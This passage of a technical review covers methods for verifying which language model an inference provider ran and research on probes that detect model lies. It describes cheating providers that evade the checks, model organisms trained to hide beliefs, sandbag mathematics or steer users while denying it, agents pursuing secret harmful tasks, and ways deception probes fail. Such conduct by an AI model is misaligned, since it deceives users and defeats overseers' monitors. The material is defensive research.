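SVIP applies a trained test to hidden states. A platform that connects customers with providers trains the test once for each model. In the basic version, the provider runs the model on a prompt $x$, uses a small network $g$ to condense the last-layer activations $h(x)$ to 1,024 numbers, and sends these to the customer. The customer then uses their own network $f$ to try to recover a label that can be computed from the prompt. In an example by Sun and colleagues, the vocabulary is a, b, c and d, and the label records which of these occur, so the prompt "abcc" has the label (1, 1, 1, 0).

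This task has no value of its own, so Sun and colleagues call it a proxy task. The platform trains $f$ and $g$ only on the specified model's activations, so they should recover the label from that model's activations but not from another model's.

The test is flawed because the provider can compute the label too. It can then pass without running the model by sending numbers that produce that label. Sun and colleagues confirmed that the basic version of the test almost always fails against a provider who does this.

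The full version makes the label depend on a secret $s$, a string of 48 bits that the customer knows and the provider doesn't:

$$z = g\big(t(s) \oplus h(x)\big), \qquad \text{accept if } \lVert f(z) - y(x, s) \rVert < \eta$$

The platform gives the provider an encoded form of the secret, $t(s)$, and the provider attaches it to the activations (written $\oplus$) before condensing them. The labelling function $y(x, s)$ is now a network that produces 128 numbers and is trained to give the same prompt very different labels under different secrets. The provider can compute $z$ but not the label that $z$ has to match. The platform sets the threshold $\eta$ so that about 95% of honest answers pass.

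The secret becomes less safe with use. A provider can pose as a customer to learn how secrets relate to their encoded forms, and it can also learn from the answers it gives under one secret. The platform therefore changes each secret after 400 to 600 prompts and retrains the test after 200,000 secrets. Sun and colleagues conclude that the system can securely handle 80 to 120 million prompts between retrainings. They count it as secure if an attack fails at least half the time, which is a lenient standard. With 200,000 known pairs of secrets and encodings, an attacker recovered between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model.

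### SVIP's error rates

Sun and colleagues treat "right model" as the positive result, so they call the rejection of an honest provider a "false negative". In fault detection, this is called a false alarm. On held-out prompts from the same collection as the training data, the false-alarm rate was between 3.0% and 4.4% for five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. The test accepted at most 2.4% of the answers from any substitute.

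Both rates rose on collections of prompts that the training data didn't include. The test flagged up to 16% of honest answers and accepted up to 6.5% of substitutes. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable, partly because a customer can combine many prompts before reaching a verdict. They accept a provider if the share of prompts that pass is at least some threshold $\tau$. If an honest provider passes each prompt with probability $p$, the chance of wrongly rejecting it after $B$ prompts is at most

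$$e^{-2B(p-\tau)^2}$$

With $p$ = 0.95, $\tau$ = 0.5 and 30 prompts, this is $e^{-12.15}$, or about 0.000005. The chance reported for Llama-3.1-70B is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁹, but that figure comes from approximating the number of passes by a bell curve, which is very inaccurate so far from the mean. The exact binomial calculation gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Either number would be negligible, but both assume that errors on different prompts are independent. Suppose instead that one customer in twenty writes in an unusual style that the test always rejects, and that the other customers never get false alarms. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but 30 prompts from a customer with this style produce 30 false alarms. The chance that a randomly chosen customer wrongly accuses an honest provider therefore stays at 5%, however many prompts they send. Real errors won't be this concentrated, but the higher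 rates on new collections suggest that they depend on the kind of prompt.

The calculation also assumes that a dishonest provider cheats every time. A provider that ran Llama-2-7B instead of Llama-3.1-70B on three of 30 prompts would cause 3.8 rejections on average, compared with 0.9 for an honest provider. A customer who rejects only providers that fail half the prompts would almost never notice. Sun and colleagues suggest a statistical procedure to estimate which prompts the provider switched, but an estimate from so few rejections will be uncertain.

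The choice of substitutes is a bigger limitation. All six were different models from the specified ones, with at most 7 billion parameters, and their activations had fewer numbers. To make the activations the same length, Sun and colleagues multiplied the substitutes' activations by a random matrix, which scrambles the coordinates. SVIP then accepted them about as often as it accepted random numbers. For Llama-2-13B, it accepted between 1.8% and 2.4% of the substitutes' activations and 2.0% of the random numbers.

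SVIP's experiments did not include a quantized or finetuned copy of the specified model. Running a quantized copy is an attractive way to save money because its answers are nearly as good. Its activations are also nearly the same, so it might well pass the test. The results therefore support the claim that SVIP can detect an unrelated small model, but provide little evidence about whether it can detect a compressed version of the right one.

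### TOPLOC and the largest values

A checker who has the weights doesn't need a trained test and can instead compare the provider's activations with those from a reference run. The reference run takes less computing time than generating the answer did, because the checker already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together, whereas the provider had to generate them one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this kind of processing at three to five times that of generation.

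Sending the activations is the more resource-intensive part. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers, or 8,192 bytes, per token. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 numbers of largest magnitude, once every 32 generated tokens. Large numbers are also the most reproducible, because small ones often arise when two large numbers nearly cancel, which leaves mostly rounding error. Ong and colleagues compared the activations from generation and recomputation at the 2,048th generated token for 2,000 prompts. The exponent, which gives a number's size as a power of two, matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

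Each value also needs its position in the list. Storing both takes six bytes per value, or 768 bytes in total. TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Suppose there are only three large values: 2 at position 1, 3 at position 2 and 6 at position 3. The polynomial $x^2 - 2x + 3$ gives these values, so the provider can send its three coefficients and leave out the positions. The checker finds the three largest values in the reference run and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the reference run has a large value at position 4 instead, the polynomial gives 11, which probably won't match the value there.

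With 128 points, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. TOPLOC also stores the two-byte divisor used to shorten the positions, for a total of 258 bytes per 32 tokens. It uses modular arithmetic on integers, so the encoding adds no rounding errors of its own.

TOPLOC then compares the exponent and mantissa of each number. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, 6.5 is stored as 1.625 × 2². Its exponent is 2, and its mantissa is the fraction after the leading 1, stored as 0.625 × 128 = 80. The number 6.6 has the same exponent and a mantissa of 83, so the mantissas differ by 3. TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the remaining values have a mean difference above 10 or a median difference above 8.

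Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even across different GPUs and software. Adding a short instruction to always praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy in distinguishing honest runs from altered ones.

This accuracy depends on what Ong and colleagues tested. They chose the thresholds after examining errors from some of the same experiments, so a new kind of GPU could still cause false alarms. Their test of numerical precision covered only 32-bit numbers and bf16. A provider that claims 32-bit numbers but uses bf16 is easy to detect, because the last 16 bits are missing from every value. They acknowledge that 8-bit inference was only narrowly distinguishable from bf16, and that slight finetuning or small prompt changes would be harder to detect.

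### Random projections and compressed models

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods by Karvonen and colleagues, also needs a reference run but compresses the activations differently. The provider and the checker use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which turns an activation $a$ with $D$ numbers into a fingerprint with only $k$ numbers. The provider sends $Pa$. The checker computes its own activation $\hat a$ for the same token and measures

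$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert$$

The method works because a random projection shrinks all distances by about the same factor, $\sqrt{k/D}$. With 4,096 numbers and a fingerprint of eight, the factor is about 0.044. If rounding moves an activation by 1 unit and quantization moves it by 5, the fingerprints will typically differ by about 0.044 and 0.22, so the change from quantization is still about five times as large. A single fingerprint of eight numbers is quite noisy, but averaging over several tokens reduces the noise.

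Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately misconfigured. The table shows results for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B with two faults. The first quantizes the weights to 4 bits. The second stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens (the KV cache) in 8 bits, which changes the activations less. The columns marked "below 1%" count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate under 1%, and their scores are rescaled so that chance is still 0.5.

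| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUROC | 4-bit weights, below 1% | 8-bit cache, AUROC | 8-bit cache, below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999. A service that can tolerate few false alarms needs about four tokens, and detecting the 8-bit cache as reliably takes about 16, or roughly a sentence of text.

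A test in which the provider used the wrong random seed to choose its tokens shows why the restricted columns matter. The seed affects which token the model picks but not the activations for a given text, so there should have been nothing to detect, but the score had an AUROC of about 0.87. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such effects to hardware, because the honest runs came from several kinds of machine and the faulty ones all came from one. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the score was no better than chance.

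### Why TOPLOC misses compression that DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization. Ong and colleagues' claim of perfect accuracy is compatible with this result because they never tested 4-bit weights. They chose one set of thresholds for all models in bf16, wide enough to accept the honest run that deviated most. Quantizing a model changes the activations much less than switching to a different model does, so a quantized model can stay within these thresholds.

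The 128 values still contain the necessary information. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted a classifier to TOPLOC's scores for each model and type of fault, it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens too. The remaining difference is how much data the provider must send. To detect the 8-bit cache in Llama 3.1 8B with a restricted score of at least 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 0.3 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.6. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on a different type of GPU from the checker's, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes per token, respectively.

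A fitted classifier needs examples of both faulty and honest runs. The faulty runs are easy to make, since a checker with the weights can quantize them too. It is harder to decide which runs count as honest. One widely used software library ran Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly, but its tokens differed from the reference about as much as those from the model with the 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues left these runs out of the honest pool. They argue that the customer must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. However, leaving the runs out means that a provider who used the library in good faith would fail the check.

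### Consistency and generation

A match shows that the activations are the ones the model produces for the text, but not that the model wrote the text. If a provider ran the right model over a newspaper paragraph, TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR would both accept the result, because the reference run would produce the same activations from it. Karvonen and colleagues call a match a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect a provider who writes the answer with a small model and then runs the large one over it.

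Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a provider gains little, since it must still run the full model. This argument is only partly convincing. The provider does need hardware that can hold the full model, but by their own figures, processing finished text has three to five times the throughput of generating it. SVIP is easier to cheat because it uses only the activations for the prompt, so any model could generate the answer.

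To check generation, one has to check the choice of each token. One common method of sampling adds a random number $g_i$ to the model's score $\ell_i$ for each token and picks the token with the highest total. The second method by Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR, requires the provider to draw these random numbers from a seed that the checker knows. The checker reruns the model on the text and computes how far the provider's token $t$ falls short of the best one:

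$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the random numbers matter. Suppose $T$ is 1 and two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider should choose the second token. A provider who returns the first gets a gap of $\delta$ = 0.3. Rounding can occasionally cause a small gap when two totals are nearly equal, but in honest runs over 98% of the tokens match exactly.

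Token-DiFR checks the output tokens instead of the provider's hidden states. If the tokens match, the customer has the text that the right model would have written with this seed, whatever the provider ran. This check is less sensitive, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same tokens. It needed 300 tokens instead of two to detect 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when a customer needs high confidence.

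Token-DiFR was also tested on five companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B to the public, with the temperature set to zero to remove the randomness and the need for a shared seed. Groq's answers were close to the bf16 reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but at least two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that something differs from the reference, but not that the provider cheated. A provider could also evade this test by running the full model only when a request sets the temperature to zero.

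### Avoiding a full rerun

Methods that use a reference run require the checker to run the model. Anchuri and colleagues avoid this by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider commits to every activation in the run. The checker then picks a random output neuron, recomputes it from its inputs, picks one of those inputs at random, and repeats the process back to the prompt. Checking isolated neurons works less well, because a wrong run may differ from the right one only in late layers, and checks in earlier layers would pass.

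This takes milliseconds, whereas a cryptographic proof takes minutes. The guarantee is weaker, however. It covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially from the specified one, so it may not cover a lightly compressed copy. The claim that nobody can forge a convincing set of activations is also unproven, though several attempts to break it have failed.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also has the provider commit to its hidden states, and selects which layers to inspect by their estimated importance for the output. For LLaMA2, this adds 0.97% to inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker, who doesn't need a GPU. But Baser and colleagues point out that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance". A commitment only prevents the provider from changing the numbers later, so the provider can still commit to wrong ones. The chance of detecting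 wrong numbers depends on which parts the checker inspects.

### The cost of an exact proof

Generating cryptographic proofs has become considerably faster since zkLLM, a 2024 system that needs around 15 minutes per proof. Sun and colleagues report that checking a zkLLM proof takes about four seconds. Ong and colleagues list the checking time as 803 seconds, but Sun and colleagues give that figure for generating the proof.

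*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself, far less than the usual factor of 1,000 or more. The customer can check the proof in 19 seconds on one processor core without the weights. The proof also covers the choice of tokens and where the answer stops, so it shows that the model generated the answer, not only that the answer is consistent with the model. The proof is 134.8 MiB, compared with about 32 KB for TOPLOC on an answer of the same length.

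| Method | What the checker needs | Data from the provider | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIP | A trained test and a secret | 4 KB per prompt | The activations for the prompt resemble the right model's |
| TOPLOC | The weights and a reference run | 8 bytes per token | The activations fit the text, within wide limits |
| Activation-DiFR | The weights and a reference run | 0.3 to 7 bytes per token for an 8-bit cache | The activations fit the text, within narrow limits |
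| Token-DiFR | The weights, a reference run and the seed | Only the text | The right model would have chosen these tokens |
| Sable | A published commitment to the weights | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | An integer version of the model produced exactly these tokens |

The last row has an important restriction, because Sable can't prove ordinary floating-point inference, whose result depends on the order of operations. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step. On a standard set of texts, this version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the bf16 model on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. Two Qwen3 models lost less, staying within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The proof gives an exact guarantee about the integer version but doesn't measure how close it is to the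 original. This matters to a customer who worries about compression, because the integer version is itself compressed.

Sable also suits only models with public weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg describes FlashProve, a competing system by Anthropic that keeps the weights secret and has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 MB per request. But according to Solberg, a proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but by a looser standard, and neither setting checks random sampling.

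## What does a trained probe establish about an activation?

Even an exact proof that the claimed model produced an activation does not show what the activation represents. Researchers usually use a probe to find out, and how much its outputs can be trusted depends on what it learned from its training examples.

### From a weighted sum to an attention probe

Alain and Bengio proposed probes for neural networks in 2016, in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. For a yes-or-no property, such a probe passes the weighted sum of an activation's numbers through a logistic function, which turns any score into a probability:

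$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h+b)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. To train a probe that tells French from English texts, researchers adjust the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ to reduce a penalty, which is $-\ln p$ for a French text and $-\ln(1-p)$ for an English one. The penalty is 0.13 for a French text that scores 2 and 2.13 for one that scores −2. Each training step moves $v$ in proportion to $(y-p)\,h$, where $y$ is 1 for French and 0 for English, so the texts the probe gets most wrong change $v$ most.

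A text has an activation at every token, and a linear probe has to read either one position or an average over many. An average can hide a short signal. If 99 tokens score −1 and one token scores 9, the average is −0.9. An attention probe learns a second list of weights, $q$, that determines how much each token counts:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v\cdot h_t) + b, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot h_u}}$$

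If $q\cdot h_t$ is 6 for the decisive token and 0 for the other 99, the decisive token gets a weight of 0.80. With $b$ = 0, the total score is then 7.0.

### Readable, used and correctly labelled

Suppose a probe distinguishes French from English with 99% accuracy on new texts. This is good evidence that the language can be read from the activations. It does not establish that the model uses this information, or that the probe responds to the language itself rather than to something that accompanies it.

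Suppose a network's last activation is (x, y), where x measures how positive a text is and y is 1 for French and 0 for English. A probe can read the language perfectly from y, but if the network's output is 3x, changing y never changes the output. If all the French texts in the training data are longer than the English ones, the probe may also have learned to read length instead of language.

Even the claim that a property is readable needs checking, because a probe can learn some tasks largely on its own. With 4,096 numbers per activation and only 1,000 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on new examples exposes most of this overfitting, but a probe can still do well by memorising a label for each word if the same words recur in the test.

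Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorisation. If a probe's task is to name each word's part of speech, researchers create a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in all sentences, so "dog" might always be 7. Because the labels are random, the probe has to learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 90% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and its success on the real task would be weak evidence that the activations represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks used as probes were often hardly more accurate than linear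 probes, but much less selective.

A control task doesn't show whether a probe detects the intended property or a correlate of it. If the French texts in a dataset are longer than the English ones, a probe trained to detect French could track length instead and still have high selectivity, because the activation also encodes length. To rule this out, researchers need examples in which the property and the correlate don't occur together, such as short French texts and long English ones.

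Testing whether the model uses the information requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activation and observe the output. They can remove everything that lies along the probe's direction. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

With $h$ = (5, 0) and $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), $h\cdot u$ is 3. Subtracting $3u$ from $h$ gives $h'$ = (3.2, −2.4), which has a reading of zero along $u$. If the output stays the same, the model didn't need this direction to produce it, although the same information may exist elsewhere in the network. If the output changes in the expected way, as when Park, Choe and Veitch turned "king" into "queen", the model probably does use the direction. A large change to an activation can also disrupt the model by moving the activation outside its normal range, so researchers should compare the effect with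 that of equally large changes in random directions.

### Instructions to lie

Lie detection is a hard case for probes because the probe has to verify the model's own statements. Anyone can check whether a text is French, but labelling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model believes, because most of this research defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false.

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to tell a model to lie. Kumar did this in the Gemma 3 experiments described earlier, but the models didn't always comply, and between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the probe performed almost equally well whether the model gave a false answer (AUROC 1.000) or the right one despite the instruction (0.998). The probe therefore detected the instruction to lie more than the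 lie itself. Kumar considers it possible that the probe detected an intention to deceive, but thinks the results better support the simpler explanation that it detected the instruction.

The probes also did worse when the style of the answers changed. Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot. A probe trained on plain answers from the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.993 on plain answers but averaged 0.485, about chance, over the eight styles. Probes for the three smaller models averaged between 0.609 and 0.759. Kumar suggests that honest and deceptive answers differ slightly in wording, that the probe learns these differences, and that a style instruction overwrites them. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which would explain why the probe for the largest model did worst.

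When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the remaining four rose to 0.983. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure, but the layer seems to have mattered more. The retrained probe read layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained only on plain answers at layer 34 already averaged 0.921 on the remaining four styles. The extra training data therefore added only about 0.06. The retrained probe may also still be detecting the instruction, only more reliably.

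A probe for one kind of deception may fail on another. Kumar's probe for instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on cases where the 27-billion-parameter model contradicted its own earlier answers under pressure, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) reports a similar reversal on questions of this type, where a standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374. The wording of the instructions used to create the training examples affected the probes' performance most. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters who contradict known facts, and also attributes the differences between the probes mainly to their training data.

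A probe can detect deception in text that the probed model didn't write. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, over records of tasks that a Gemini model had performed. A probe on GLM's activations had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting records in which Gemini had falsified something, although it caught only 56.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%. GLM had no access to Gemini's internal state, so the probe must have relied on evidence in the text. A probe with a high AUROC on a model's own text could also be relying on such evidence, unless the text contains none.

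### Showing that a model believes the opposite

A better test would use models that lie without being told to in the conversation. Researchers can train a model organism, which is a model with a planted fault, to give false answers about itself. But training a model to say that the sky is green doesn't guarantee that it lies. It may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the answer as a reflex, and in either case a lie detector would be right not to flag the answer.

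In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. This casts doubt on earlier successes and failures in lie detection. Checking first that a model holds the hidden belief is a partly circular remedy, because showing that a model believes something it denies is already a way of detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore build reliable test cases only for lies that they can expose by some other method.

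Cooney and colleagues used the models' written reasoning for this purpose. They trained 13 organisms from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before answering. The organisms have seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations, praising themselves over competing models or deliberately doing badly at mathematics in English. To create each organism, the researchers gave the base model an instruction describing the behaviour, collected its answers to about 2,000 questions and had another model make small corrections to them. They then finetuned the base model on these answers, without the instruction.

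One model organism assumes that the user is a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it chooses the feminine form "allée" and explains why in its reasoning. When the user asks directly about their gender, it reasons that it should hide what it knows and then answers that it doesn't know. Cooney and colleagues discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

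The organisms had learned to write this reasoning in training, so it might not reflect how they reach their answers. To check, the researchers gave some of them new tasks in which the belief was relevant but not mentioned. The organisms with a belief about gender used it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. On 94% of new questions, the organisms that did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so. Cooney and colleagues still describe all this as probabilistic evidence, so some of the labels may be wrong.

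### Prompted lies and trained lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues also tested prompted lying on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They paired trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt with 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Some lying instructions asked for a lie directly, and others used pressure or role-play.

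Two kinds of probe were trained for each model. The Apollo probe, based on a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and its score is averaged over the tokens of an answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the token where the model replies "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions. A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the instruction.

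All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but the first three did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians, and the prompted lies come from the corresponding base models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so a detector that never flags an answer scores 0.5.

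| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gives an advantage to a judge that reads it. Its accuracy would probably be lower for a model that also conceals its lies in its reasoning.

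The Apollo probe's AUROC matches that of the Did-You-Lie probe, and its scores still tended to be higher for lies than for honest answers. It seems almost useless by balanced accuracy because Cooney and colleagues set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold fitted these interrogations badly. They also found an error in how the original study's code set its threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

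The two probes probably failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test on base models that were given the hidden behaviour as an instruction instead of being finetuned. The Apollo probe was close to chance here too, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that finetuning caused its lower accuracy on the finetuned models.

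Cooney and colleagues conclude that these detectors may be useful alongside other methods but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Even on prompted lies from GLM 5.1, a large recent model, the best detector that read a single layer or output probabilities had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

### Probes trained on more varied falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Nearly all the labels depend on the conversation alone. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the assistant tells the user that it passed. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a contextual falsehood. Labelling an introspective falsehood, such as denying a hidden goal, requires knowing something about the model.

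Most of the training conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". After a false answer, "Yes" is another falsehood and "No" is an honest admission. The same conversation can therefore have either label, depending on the reply, so a probe can't classify these examples correctly just by detecting that the model was told to lie. This addresses the problem in Kumar's data.

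Hollinsworth and colleagues also gave the probes more input. Their axial probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange, applying attention first across tokens and then across layers. At test time, they run the probe once with "Yes" and once with "No" inserted as the model's reply to a follow-up question. They use the difference between the two scores, which cancels any effect the preceding conversation has on both.

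The first test of the probes used AI agents that do a legitimate task while secretly pursuing a second, harmful one. On SHADE-Arena, a collection of such tasks, the best probe AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. On BashArena, another collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The agents were instructed to pursue the harmful task, but the negative examples included steps they took before acting on that instruction. A probe that reacted only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

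Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off at 153,000 examples. A more complex probe made less difference on most large models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes from several layers.

The probes also worked on introspective falsehoods. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts. They then gave the model a hint pointing to a different answer, and tested whether a probe could tell when it had followed the hint against its earlier judgment. The axial probe was nearly perfect for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

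The training data limits these results. Other models wrote all the conversations, except for small shares of the data for two models, and most of the settings were simple and artificial. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception* (9 November 2026) supplies more realistic agent tasks from several fields, and uses them both to train new probes and to test those trained on the earlier collection.

### Why the two studies disagree

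Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues, all based on the newer Qwen version, and one new organism. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. The axial probe clearly did better than the earlier probes, but comparing an AUROC of 0.997 with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 exaggerates the difference.

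| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Factual statements or questions about cities | Conversations from 28 sources |
| Activations | One layer | Six layers |
| Score | From one answer | Difference between "Yes" and "No" |
| Organisms | 13, from two base models | Seven of these and a new one, from one base model |
| Cases kept | Lies visible in the reasoning | Lies that a judge of the reasoning flags, and honest answers it passes |
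| Median AUROC | 0.75 for each probe | 0.91 for the axial probe |

Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't show which one produced the improvement. More varied data is a plausible cause, given the results on SHADE-Arena, but variety hasn't always helped. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied dataset, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

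Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found even less benefit when they finetuned language models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC was 0.95 for kinds of lie in the training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 for others, and combining more kinds in training didn't help. The finetuned models seem to have learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreement with the user. The experiment doesn't contradict the results for probes on a fixed model, because it changed the model itself and used only about 5,000 examples per training set. It does show that training on a mixture of examples won't necessarily teach a model a general concept of lying.

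A simple baseline using the organisms' output probabilities separated lies from honest denials about as well as a probe on their activations. After a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Ranking the denials by this difference gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. This also makes the case for probes less clear, and the improvement over the earlier study may be partly due to the choice of question and cases.

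An organism's lies are all about its own hidden behaviour, while its honest denials are about other behaviours, so a probe might also be responding to the topic that finetuning made prominent. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two organisms that both denied having the same goal, though only one had it. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, so the topic of the question can't explain the result. But the two sets of activations come from different weights, so the probe could still be responding to a trace of the finetuning that made the topic familiar to one organism, rather than to whether the denial is false.

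### When a missed lie may not be a lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the weak result on the mathematics organism isn't the probe's error. They think the organism may not believe that it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it. The organism often reasons about underperforming on new mathematics questions, but a belief that guides its work on a problem may still be absent when it discusses its goals.

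They support this explanation by showing that adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. But the example also makes the organism's denial contradict the conversation, which is the kind of falsehood the probe learned to detect in training. The AUROC should therefore improve whether the probe originally missed the denial because the organism lacked the relevant belief or because the probe was weak.

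When the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, the new organism steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. The probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997, catching 94% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt describes the user as a free customer, the organism behaves like the original model and also denies the goal. The probe flagged only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this role the organism "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the low flag rate is correct, but an auditor who tested the organism only as a free customer would miss that the same weights steer business customers towards Bird Labs.

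## Can a model notice that its own activations were altered?

The lie detectors in the previous section read a model's activations to check its statements. Researchers have also asked models to report on their own activations. If a model could detect that an operator had added a vector to its residual stream, a customer could find out by asking the model, without access to the server. In this research, a model "notices" a change if its answers depend reliably on whether the change happened, which doesn't imply conscious experience.

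### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey sent the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before the model's reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words leaves a vector $v$ that represents what is specific to bread. The test then adds this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model handles a different prompt:

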